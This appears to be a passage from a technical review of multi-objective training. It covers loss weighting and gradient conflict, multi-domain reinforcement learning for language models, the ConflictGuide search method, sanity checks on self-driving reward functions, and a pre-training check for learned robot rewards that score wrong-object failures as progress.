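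Xin and colleagues attribute the improvements reported in earlier studies to poor tuning of the weighted sums. When they picked the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from only three widely spaced values, the results varied six to seven times as much as when they repeated a run with different random numbers. A new method can therefore look better simply because its learning rate happened to suit it.

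Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline. They added up the losses with equal weights and used standard regularisation to discourage overfitting. This matched or beat the specialised methods on popular tests. They suspect that those methods work partly as regularisation. The translation results cast some doubt on this. Romanian had much less training data than French, so regularisation should have mattered most there, yet a sum with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 did better on new text than any specialised method.

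The translation experiments found no sign that specialised methods reached better models than tuned weights did, but fixed weights can still leave gaps in a Pareto front. Hu and colleagues trace those gaps to what they call "gradient disagreement", a failure of weighted sums that follows from the shape of the set of achievable losses.

### Language models trained in several domains

By 2026, much of this debate had shifted to language models that learn mathematics, coding, conversation and other skills through reinforcement learning. Each answer is rewarded by the standards of its own domain, so the conflict is between updates for different kinds of questions.

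*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little conflict between training domains. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They compared training one model on all five domains together with training a specialist in each and then teaching a single model to imitate the specialists. Mixing the domains averaged 61.2 across nine tests, against 61.6 for the other approach, and took 58.3% as much computing time. The mixed model beat the specialists in mathematics, instruction following and tool use, but scored about two points below the coding specialist on both coding tests.

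Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, found more interference in a model of the same size. They trained it in mathematics, chat and instruction following, separately and together:

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

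Mixing improved all three skills but left each below the level of its specialist. The two studies' results may differ because of their domains, since programs could check the answers in *To Mix or To Merge*, while another model graded the chat answers in CARE-RL. Zhang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have left less capacity for all three skills. Neither study tested these explanations.

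Zhang and colleagues tested modular gradient surgery, which corrects conflicting gradients within each part of the network separately. Lin, Wang and colleagues also tested it in *One Step, One Lead* (2026). The table gives the average scores from each study, on that study's own scale.

| Model | Plain mixing | Gradient surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 47.8 | 49.3 |
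| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Lin and colleagues) | 0.430 | 0.456 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Lin and colleagues) | 0.351 | 0.327 |

Gradient surgery helped three of the four models, but the fourth model's coding score fell from 0.212 to 0.088. A penalty for moving too far from the original model raised the fourth model's average to 0.370, which fits Kurin and colleagues' view that regularisation can produce much of the improvement. However, the penalty made almost no difference to the 30-billion-parameter model.

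Both studies also propose newer methods. Zhang and colleagues train the domains one after another and record the main directions in which the parameters move at each stage. Later stages keep only a fifth of any movement that reverses those directions and slightly enlarge movement along them. Their full system averaged 50.7 on Qwen3-4B, but it also used a better reward model for chat. Without that reward model, it averaged 49.5, about the same as gradient surgery.

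Lin and colleagues give one domain more weight at each step and discourage changes that would undo the previous step. Their method scored 0.482 on the larger model, well above gradient surgery. On the smaller model it scored only 0.374, close to the simple penalty's 0.370.

These results are less convincing than they look because the plain mixes used equal amounts of data from every domain. Neither study compared its method with plain mixes across a range of domain weights, the comparison that had weakened the earlier claims. A well-chosen mix might still match the newer methods.

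### Why opposed gradients don't prove a trade-off

If gradients at the start of training predicted the finished model, a designer could find trade-offs very cheaply. The two gradients from the earlier example show why they may not. Call the parameters x and y, and suppose the losses are:

L₁ = ½(3x + y + 1)²

L₂ = ½(−x + ½y + 1)²

When x and y are both zero, each loss is 0.5 and the gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 0.5). The first step of gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses, with steps of 0.1 times its gradient, raises L₂ from 0.50 to 0.63. By the third step L₂ is below 0.50 again, and after 50 steps both losses are below 0.002. Both are zero at x = 0.2 and y = −1.6.

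These losses have no trade-off, yet their gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.71 at every training step. Gradients that conflict throughout training therefore don't prove that the finished model must sacrifice one objective for the other.

Two losses can conflict even if their gradients agree at the start of training. Suppose a model has a single parameter x that starts at zero, and its losses are (x − 1)² and (x − 2)². Both losses fall as x rises to 1, but between 1 and 2 their gradients oppose each other. No value of x makes both losses zero, so the trade-off is permanent. Training also usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the sign of the gradients' inner product at one step may depend on which examples were in the batch.

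Experiments on real networks support this caution. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on a main task together with auxiliary tasks that might help it. From a partly trained model, they took one joint training step and measured its effect on the main task. Gradient conflict did not correlate strongly with harm, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary tasks with a penalty on large parameters. Such a penalty can improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting, even when its gradient opposes the main task's gradient.

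One task can also harm another when their gradients barely conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network that predicted the electrical resistivity and hardness of alloys. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0002 across 200 passes through the data, repeated with five random seeds, so the gradients were almost exactly at right angles. But when the researchers increased the resistivity data from 5,000 to 25,000 samples, the share of variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

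Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They made one training step on mathematics and one on chat, then measured how much the chat step had harmed the model's performance on mathematics. The two gradients agreed in 9 of 16 repetitions, but in some of those the chat step still did substantial damage. Over the whole experiment, the gradient measures correlated only weakly with damage, at about −0.2.

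A measure of whether the second step reversed the first did better, with a correlation of 0.40 with the damage (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69). It is based on the words in the model's answers whose probabilities the mathematics step lowered and the chat step raised again. The interval is wide, and the measure is available only after both steps. The experiment also updated just 2.5% of the model's parameters, so it is weak evidence about a full training run.

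### Pilot runs and task grouping

Measuring accuracy in a pilot run is more promising than measuring gradients. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) compared networks trained on one task with networks trained on several. They compared the networks' accuracy on new data at the same training loss on the task, rather than at the same time in training. This separates what a network has learned from how fast it is learning.

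In one experiment, researchers split a set of clothing images in half and treated each half as a task. Training on both halves improved accuracy on the first. When the researchers scrambled the labels in the second half, joint training reduced accuracy on the first half. Both effects were visible while the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value. Results were similar for photographs of objects, faces and streets, and for language tasks. Where joint training had a large final effect, it appeared within a few passes through the data and usually lasted.

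Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of gradient conflict. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation of the training loss, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. A designer with the budget for a pilot should therefore briefly train networks on each task alone and on the tasks together, then compare their performance on new data.

The study doesn't give a success rate for such a pilot. Mueller and colleagues focused on tasks where the final effect was large, so it's unclear how often a small early difference would disappear. They also took their early measurements on the full-size network, so the results don't show how well a smaller pilot model would predict the outcome.

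Task grouping compares training tasks together with training them alone to decide which tasks should share a network. The compute needed rises quickly with the number of tasks. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, so testing every pair and every task alone takes 55 pilot runs. If each pilot run uses 5% of the compute of a full run, the total is equivalent to 2.75 full runs. Testing all 1,023 possible groups would take the equivalent of about 51 full runs.

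Testing only pairs takes less compute, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *To Mix or To Merge*, merging the mathematics and coding specialists raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 77.7 to 80.3 but lowered a coding score from 65.0 to 60.4. Whether to combine the two domains therefore depends on which skill matters more.

Testing tasks one at a time can also miss benefits. Training in any of the other four domains alone did not improve tool use, but mixing them with tool-use training raised the tool-use score from 59.1 to 60.7. The model apparently needed some practice with tools before its other skills could help.

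ForkMerge, a method from Jiang and colleagues, runs the pilot test during training. It regularly splits the model into two copies, trains one on the main task alone and the other on all the tasks, and then looks for the blend of the two that does best on validation data. Training continues from that blend. This requires training two copies, while an ordinary search over task weights needs a full training run for every setting it tries.

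Their analysis also distinguishes weak from strong negative transfer. In weak negative transfer, the auxiliary task does harm at some loss weights but not others, so choosing a better weight solves the problem. In strong negative transfer, it does harm at every weight. Telling the two apart requires pilot runs at more than one weight.

### How ConflictGuide names a conflict

*ConflictGuide*, from September 2026, measures competing behaviours directly instead of examining gradients. It extends AutoResearch, a procedure in which a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) repeatedly edits a model's training code. AutoResearch scores each edit with a short training run and keeps the edit if the score improves.

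A single score can hide a trade-off, as a total loss can, so ConflictGuide identifies two behaviours that may conflict and reports each separately.

To identify them, it uses its taxonomy of 110 mechanisms, which the researchers built from the literature:

| Cause | Mechanisms | Would more computing power help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | 13 | Partly | Better local detail weakens overall structure |
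| Built-in assumptions that don't fit the data | 19 | No | A model suited to smooth patterns misses sudden changes |
| Information lost in compression | 14 | No | A compact summary omits needed details |
| Differences between training and use | 13 | No | Resistance to manipulated inputs lowers ordinary accuracy |
| New learning against old | 13 | Partly | A new task overwrites an earlier skill |
| Exploration against exploitation | 11 | Partly | More varied outputs contain more mistakes |
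| Human values and rules | 13 | No | Fairness criteria cannot all hold |
| Unreliable labels | 7 | No | Annotators label the same item differently |
| Measures that miss the real goal | 7 | No | A score improves while the intended result gets worse |

The third column comes from a thought experiment about whether 100 times as much computing power would remove the conflict. The taxonomy also classifies where a conflict appears by space, time, part of the model, type of data, group of people, or objective.

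Gradient conflict can be a symptom of one of the nine causes in the table, or it can come only from sharing parameters, in which case the taxonomy lists it separately as a problem of optimisation. To tell which, the researchers ask whether the conflict would remain if each objective had its own parameters. If it would, one of the nine causes is responsible.

For a particular model, the agent reads the code, data description, training objective and score, then picks a mechanism. It must name two desirable behaviours, identify the part of the model that links them, and explain how improving either could harm the other. If the evidence is too weak, the agent is supposed to abstain. It makes this choice before the search and may not use the search results to justify it later.

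One of the test models predicts a fluid's motion by representing it as a combination of waves. A few strong waves carry most of the energy, so they dominate the overall error. At this stage, the agent had only hypothesised that accuracy on the strong waves competes with accuracy on the weaker ones, because the same network components produce both.

The agent then writes probes, which measure the behaviours. For the fluid model, the main probe is the error on the weaker waves relative to their energy. Two further measurements detect edits that reduce this error by making predictions of the strong waves or the far future worse.

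A probe must also pass tests before the search uses it. Repeating runs without edits shows how much the measurement varies by chance, and comparing versions of the model shows whether the probe detects real differences. For the fluid model, the researchers first tested three variants of the network with three random seeds each. They later ran four comparisons without edits to set the threshold for a meaningful change. Researchers can therefore name a conflict without training a network, but they need pilot runs to confirm that the probe works.

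### The two-stage search

In ConflictGuide, the agent usually makes 100 proposals seeing only the score, then another 100 seeing the probe results as well. In the second stage, the program still keeps any edit that clearly improves the score. It can also keep an edit that barely improves the score if the probes show the conflict has eased enough, but it never keeps one that makes the score worse.

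The researchers tested this on five kinds of model. To isolate the effect of the probes, they continued each search from the same point with and without them. The share of proposals that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% without the probes to 13.1% with them, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%.

Compared with the score-only searches, ConflictGuide reduced the main error by up to 28% and the error related to the conflict by up to 14%. These are the best cases. The researchers ran three searches for each model, and the gains varied widely:

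| Model and measure | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow, prediction error | 9.9% lower | 0.7% lower | 0.3% lower |
| Time series, prediction error | 28.0% lower | 21.1% lower | 8.9% lower |
| Classification in a network of linked items, log loss | 3.0% lower | 1.4% lower | 2.3% lower |
| Image compression, file size | 4.1% lower | 1.6% lower | 2.5% lower |

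The 14% figure comes from the first fluid-flow search. In the other two searches, the improvements were smaller than the normal variation between training runs. The fifth model, an image classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty, had a 28% lower log loss in its third search.

Telling the agent about the conflict from the outset worked badly when the researchers tried it on the fluid model. The share of edits that dealt with particular waves rose from 18.1% to 31.8%, and changes to other parts of the network became less common. The best model from this search had a test error of 0.0465, slightly worse than the original model's 0.0458, while the score-only search reached 0.0379.

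The researchers conclude that early feedback narrowed the search before the agent had found a good general design. But narrowing isn't always harmful. When they delayed the feedback, the share of wave-specific edits rose even further, from 12.3% to 43.4%, and the error fell to 0.0344. The timing of the feedback seems to have mattered more than the narrowing, but this comparison covers only one kind of model.

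The researchers also tested whether simpler interventions would work as well as ConflictGuide. In the third search on the image classifier, the score-only version ended with a log loss of 1.178. Adding a general instruction to avoid improving one behaviour at the expense of another didn't help, with a loss of 1.196. Showing the agent several ordinary metrics lowered the loss to 0.892, and ConflictGuide lowered it to 0.846. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from showing the agent more than one metric. For the network of linked items, the ordinary metrics made almost no difference, and only ConflictGuide produced a noticeable improvement.

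The experiments don't show whether the taxonomy itself is useful. The researchers did not compare probes based on the taxonomy with probes that an agent or engineer designed without it, and they did not systematically test whether the agent abstains when it should. They also leave the work of designing and testing probes out of their cost comparison. If a team trains a model only once, the improvement may not justify that work and 200 short training runs.

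## Reward functions for self-driving cars

A person can check much of a driving reward for conflicts on paper, whereas checking a neural network usually takes pilot runs. A simulated car receives a reward at every time step, and the total for one trip is called the return. With the reward function, a person can describe two trips, calculate their returns and see whether the better trip has the higher return.

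### How driving rewards combine their terms

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical reward with four parts:

- points for distance travelled along the lane
- points for speed, as a fraction of 80 km/h
- a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane, as a fraction of the lane's width
- a single bonus for completing the route, or a single penalty for crashing or leaving the road

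If the weights on speed and lane position are equal, driving half a lane width off centre lowers the reward as much as driving 40 km/h slower. Readers have to work out this trade-off from the formula.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These goals often compete. Progress conflicts with safety because a car takes on some risk as soon as it moves, and a comfort penalty for hard braking discourages an action that may prevent a crash. Designers can legitimately trade one goal against another, but they need to know how much of one they are giving up for the other. Most of the reward functions in the review add up the terms. This makes a hand-set collision penalty hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of the other terms.

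*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes ten published reward functions in detail, and two of them show how easy it is to overlook the rate at which speed or progress offsets a crash. One, for driving round a roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a crash and adds at most 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so the car can make up for a crash in about a fifth of a second. The original reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts crash damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002. Wrecking the car therefore cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress.

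Longer lists of weights don't make the trade-offs between objectives clearer. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets more than a dozen weights by hand, including 5 for a collision, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and 0.25 for reaching a waypoint (a marker along the route). The penalty for a collision cancels the reward for reaching 20 waypoints. Two moments of idling may outweigh a collision, depending on how often the idling penalty applies, which the weights alone don't show.

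Some recent systems vary the weights during training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), most of the weights are random and are given to the model as inputs, so that the simulated cars drive differently from one another. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second ranges from almost nothing to 2 points, while reaching a waypoint always earns 0.25. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal. For a collision, it subtracts a tenth of the car's speed plus a random amount between 0 and 3. Random weights suit a simulator that needs both reckless and careful drivers, but somebody still has to choose the weights for a car on a real road.

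### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They developed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

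| Check | Problem it looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | The reward tolerates too many crashes | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Learnable loophole | A trained car earns points through behaviour nobody wants | One mild case |
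| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out a result people care about, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms charge for the same harm, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the reward until their own algorithm behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

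Six of the checks need only the reward and a description of the task. Finding loopholes requires watching a trained car, and recognising trial-and-error design requires knowing how the researchers arrived at the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect they found no spectacular loopholes because designers had already noticed them and adjusted the weights. A reward tuned by such trial and error may work only with the algorithm, roads and training time its designer used.

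Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no other method for validating driving rewards, but they warn that the checks are hard to apply. They consider it impractical to look by hand for every behaviour that a driving reward might encourage by accident, and suggest using programs that generate dangerous traffic situations as a first step towards automatic checks.

### Rewarding a way of driving

Reward shaping adds points for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that the car gets feedback long before it reaches its destination. In the reviewed papers, cars gained points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, and lost points for changing lanes. Each of these incentives is sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

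A trade-off between two real goals can be worthwhile. If the weights are right, using more fuel to avoid a collision makes the trip better overall. But a car that gives up safety to satisfy a shaping term, such as one for staying centred in the lane, gains nothing that anyone wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how combining shaping terms with safety terms can leave a car permanently following slow traffic. It still recommends using shaping carefully, because shaping speeds up learning and nobody has found a better general substitute.

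Some forms of shaping provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose a car gains a point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses one for every metre it moves away. Driving in a circle then earns nothing, whereas a reward for metres driven would add points for every lap. If the reward function also cancels the shaping points when the trip ends, whether the car arrives or crashes, shaping adds the same total to every trip from the same starting point, so it can't change which trip scores highest. Without that last rule, a car that crashes halfway keeps half the points.

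This method, potential-based shaping, requires the designer to write down the true reward separately. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none did this, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of the two, on a racing game, reported that its car failed to take the best line through corners partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

### A crash against a parked car

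Knox and colleagues tested how reward functions rank trips by comparing two trips whose correct order is obvious. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

The table gives seven of the nine. The rewards use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

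| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a separate route planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

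In most of the failures, the reward for half a trip's progress is far larger than the penalty for the crash. The reward function with a separate route planner fails mainly because a parked car loses about 17 points every second for not driving at the desired speed.

The estimates assume that the car incurs no avoidable penalties before the crash, that routes of unknown length are 1 km long, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Most of the papers, however, discounted later rewards during training, which can make a future crash matter even less. With a typical discount of 1% per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its size. The margins are also wide. CARLA's original reward would need to penalize the crash by more than 500 points, instead of about 2, for parking to score higher.

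The crowd reward's formula gives −2,342 for the crash, but the paper prints −515.71, apparently because the calculation left out the car's speed. The paper's later results match the correct value. One of the seven failures is the reward for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards fail.

A car can also stand still and earn rewards meant for driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would keep earning.

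### The crash rate a reward accepts

A reward can pass this test and still tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −50. The crash scores lowest, as it should. Now let p be the share of trips on which the car arrives, and let it crash halfway on the rest. Driving and parking score equally when:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving over parking unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the car drives five full trips and half of another for every crash, or 55 km per crash.

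Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. In general, p is the probability of arrival at which the parked return equals p × (arrival return) + (1 − p) × (crash return), and the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip. A designer can also choose the distance per crash first and solve for the crash return. For 2,000 km between crashes on the same 10 km trips, the crash return would have to be −1,995 instead of −50.

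The two published rewards that passed the first test have indifference points of one crash per 0.11 km for the intersection reward and one per 1.02 km for the crowd reward. The other seven have no indifference point, because a car that crashed on every trip would still score higher than a parked one.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, an estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. That ratio implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes.

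The estimate is rough, and the comparison isn't quite fair. Police reports miss many minor collisions. The two strictest rewards come from tasks only 20 and 40 metres long, with a hazard on every trip, while teenagers also drive on empty roads. Correcting for these differences could narrow the gap a good deal, but is unlikely to close it.

The accepted crash rate can also depend on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so a parked car loses 1 point by the 20-second time limit. A harder version of the task allows 60 seconds, so the parked car loses 3 points. If nothing else changed, the longer limit would lower the accepted distance per crash from 111 metres to 47.

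The test measures when a car should refuse to drive, not how safely it will drive. Under CARLA's original reward, a car that crashes halfway loses about 500 points it could have earned from further progress, so it will learn to avoid crashes that are easy to avoid. The small penalty for a crash matters when driving safely means making less progress, as in thick fog, where the right decision may be to wait.

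### Whether heavy penalties stop a car from learning

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a trip and loses 1,995 for crashing, and a partly trained car crashes on one trip in a hundred. Its average return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,995, or about −10, so it would do better by staying parked. Training may then teach the car not to move, which would prevent it from learning to drive better.

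Knox and colleagues reply that researchers should solve this problem through the training method, for example by starting with a car that already drives fairly well or by using explicit, carefully designed shaping. They add that no fixed low penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car already drives. They propose writing down the true penalty first, then starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

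This reply is convincing about what the final reward should contain. But the researchers did not train a car this way, and they leave it to future research to show that it works.

*CaRL* (2025) offers some evidence that driving rewards need less shaping than designers thought. It rewards only route completion, and reduces that reward by multiplying it by a smaller factor while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. When each training update used 1,024 samples of experience instead of 256, this simple reward outperformed a complex sum of terms. Designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize a crash. If a crash only ended the trip, a car that crashed halfway would keep half the reward, while a parked car would get nothing.

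Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. US government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. A designer could add that to the cost of fuel, repairs and passengers' time without choosing weights. Other outcomes are harder to price. For instance, a passenger left halfway to a pharmacy may have lost very little or a great deal.

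Abouelazm and colleagues prefer rulebooks, which rank rules by priority instead of weighting them. A strict ranking removes the need to decide how much of one goal to trade for another, but it can be too rigid. If avoiding every risk of collision always comes first, the car should stay parked. One system in their review sets a threshold for each goal, which can avoid this problem, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

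### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The crash test compares one pair of trips. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which the section on CACTUS introduced with the Lunar Lander study, extends the idea to many pairs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines it as:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of trips that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if both trips in each pair start from the same conditions.

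The paper's driving example uses the same returns as the calculation above: 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. It adds a fourth option, a car that arrives on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the other. This car's average return is 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above parking under the reward, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

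That score is fairly high even though the only disagreement is about whether to accept a crash on every tenth trip, because the coefficient gives this pair no more weight than the easy ones. Raising the crash penalty to 100 would give the risky car a return of −1 and bring the coefficient to 1, but one crash in 11 trips would still be acceptable under that reward. A high coefficient is therefore only as informative as the trips that people compare, so a designer worried about safety should include several with small chances of a crash.

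#### Studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished rewards for a simple game in which a character must find food and water on a small grid. They picked the reward that trained better players 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, 93% when they saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 out of 7 to below 2.

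The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking of 12 games came from a formula, the time a character spent without hunger, and the researchers judged the trained players by the same measure, so the coefficient gave participants strong evidence about the right answer. Real experts may be inconsistent or leave out something that matters.

The 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues used an expert's judgements instead. Participants who saw the coefficient chose better weights on average, although it only summarised the expert's choices and the returns for 15 pairs of landings, which both groups could already see. The summary may have helped people who were adjusting eight weights at once.

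Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights that maximized a smoothed version of the coefficient. With 148 judgements, it found weights that produced a 70% success rate in Lunar Lander, compared with 100% for the game's standard reward. They used the same method to learn two driving styles from 118 comparisons in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For an aggressive style, the program set the weight on overtaking to 2.7 and the collision penalty close to zero. For a timid style, it set the weight on overtaking to zero and the collision penalty to 2.4. The timid cars had fewer collisions than cars trained on the standard reward, but they finished in worse positions. A person still had to decide which style was better.

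#### How many comparisons are enough

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the coefficient can predict the results of training. In each round, a language model wrote ten candidate rewards, and the researchers trained cars on the five with the highest coefficients. A second model then compared the trained cars using videos and driving data, and these comparisons supplied the preferences for later rounds.

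With few preferences, the coefficient was barely more accurate than guessing at predicting which of two rewards would produce the better car. It became clearly more accurate only at around 100 preferences. The experiments collected at most 40, ten per round for up to four rounds, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the coefficient had probably not helped much. More than 100 may be needed, because they calculated the coefficient and tested it with preferences from the same set of 400.

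The smaller studies don't contradict this. Fully ranking 12 games gives 66 pairs, and the grid game is much simpler than a race against 19 other cars. The preferences in the racing study were also noisier, since the model's preferences matched those of human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. A dozen comparisons can help a designer find particular mistakes in a reward, but they are too few to rely on the coefficient for choosing between similar rewards.

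### Checking a learned reward before training

For many robot tasks, researchers no longer write the reward as a formula. They use a reward model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and scores how well the robot did. Researchers can't inspect the weight given to each objective, as they could in a formula, but they can still compare the scores the model gives different outcomes.

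Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true result.

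Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer as progress. Those attempts averaged 0.61, almost the same as the 0.64 for successes, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. The usual checks did not reveal the problem because success was rising and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. In most failures the robot achieved very little, and these attempts got low scores.

The method behind the check assumes that training raises the score while keeping the robot's behaviour close to where it started. In theory, training then multiplies each behaviour's frequency by e^(score/β) and rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A smaller β means stronger training. The robot began with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. The other failures must have had an average score of about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type,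 the new shares are about 30%, 23% and 47%, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace some of the other failures.

This leads to a check that a designer can run before training on the reward:

1. Let the robot attempt the task with its starting policy, the control program that training will later modify.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
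4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

The last step depends on the task. A wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so its score must be compared with the overall average. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the correct cube, and its score must be compared with the score for stacking the correct cube.

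The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would become more common than under the true reward in all nine studies:

| Task and reward | Predicted increase? | Predicted before training? | Wrong-object failures | Change compared with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Yes | No | 14% → 25% | +9.2 points |
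| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Yes | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's own training recipe | Yes | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, another starting policy | Yes | No | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | No | Yes | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target in first position | Yes | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in second position | No | Yes | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
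| Stacking, decoys of two colours | No | Yes | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | No | Yes | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

The stacking results are the most impressive because Luo and colleagues predicted that the same reward model would fail in one arrangement and work in two others. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and eight of them use some form of Robometer, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of reward.

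The repaired version removes the points a robot can earn by moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place and redraws the images, and Robometer scores the new images. A simpler repair, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

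The check works only for failures that somebody thought to label. On a physical robot, a person can watch videos of a few hundred attempts and mark those in which it opened the wrong drawer. But if the robot knocked over a glass while reaching the right drawer, and nobody had made a label for that, the attempt would count as a success.

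## Reward signals added together in language-model training

Robometer gave each robot attempt a single score. A language model's answer usually gets several, because a correct answer can still be rude.

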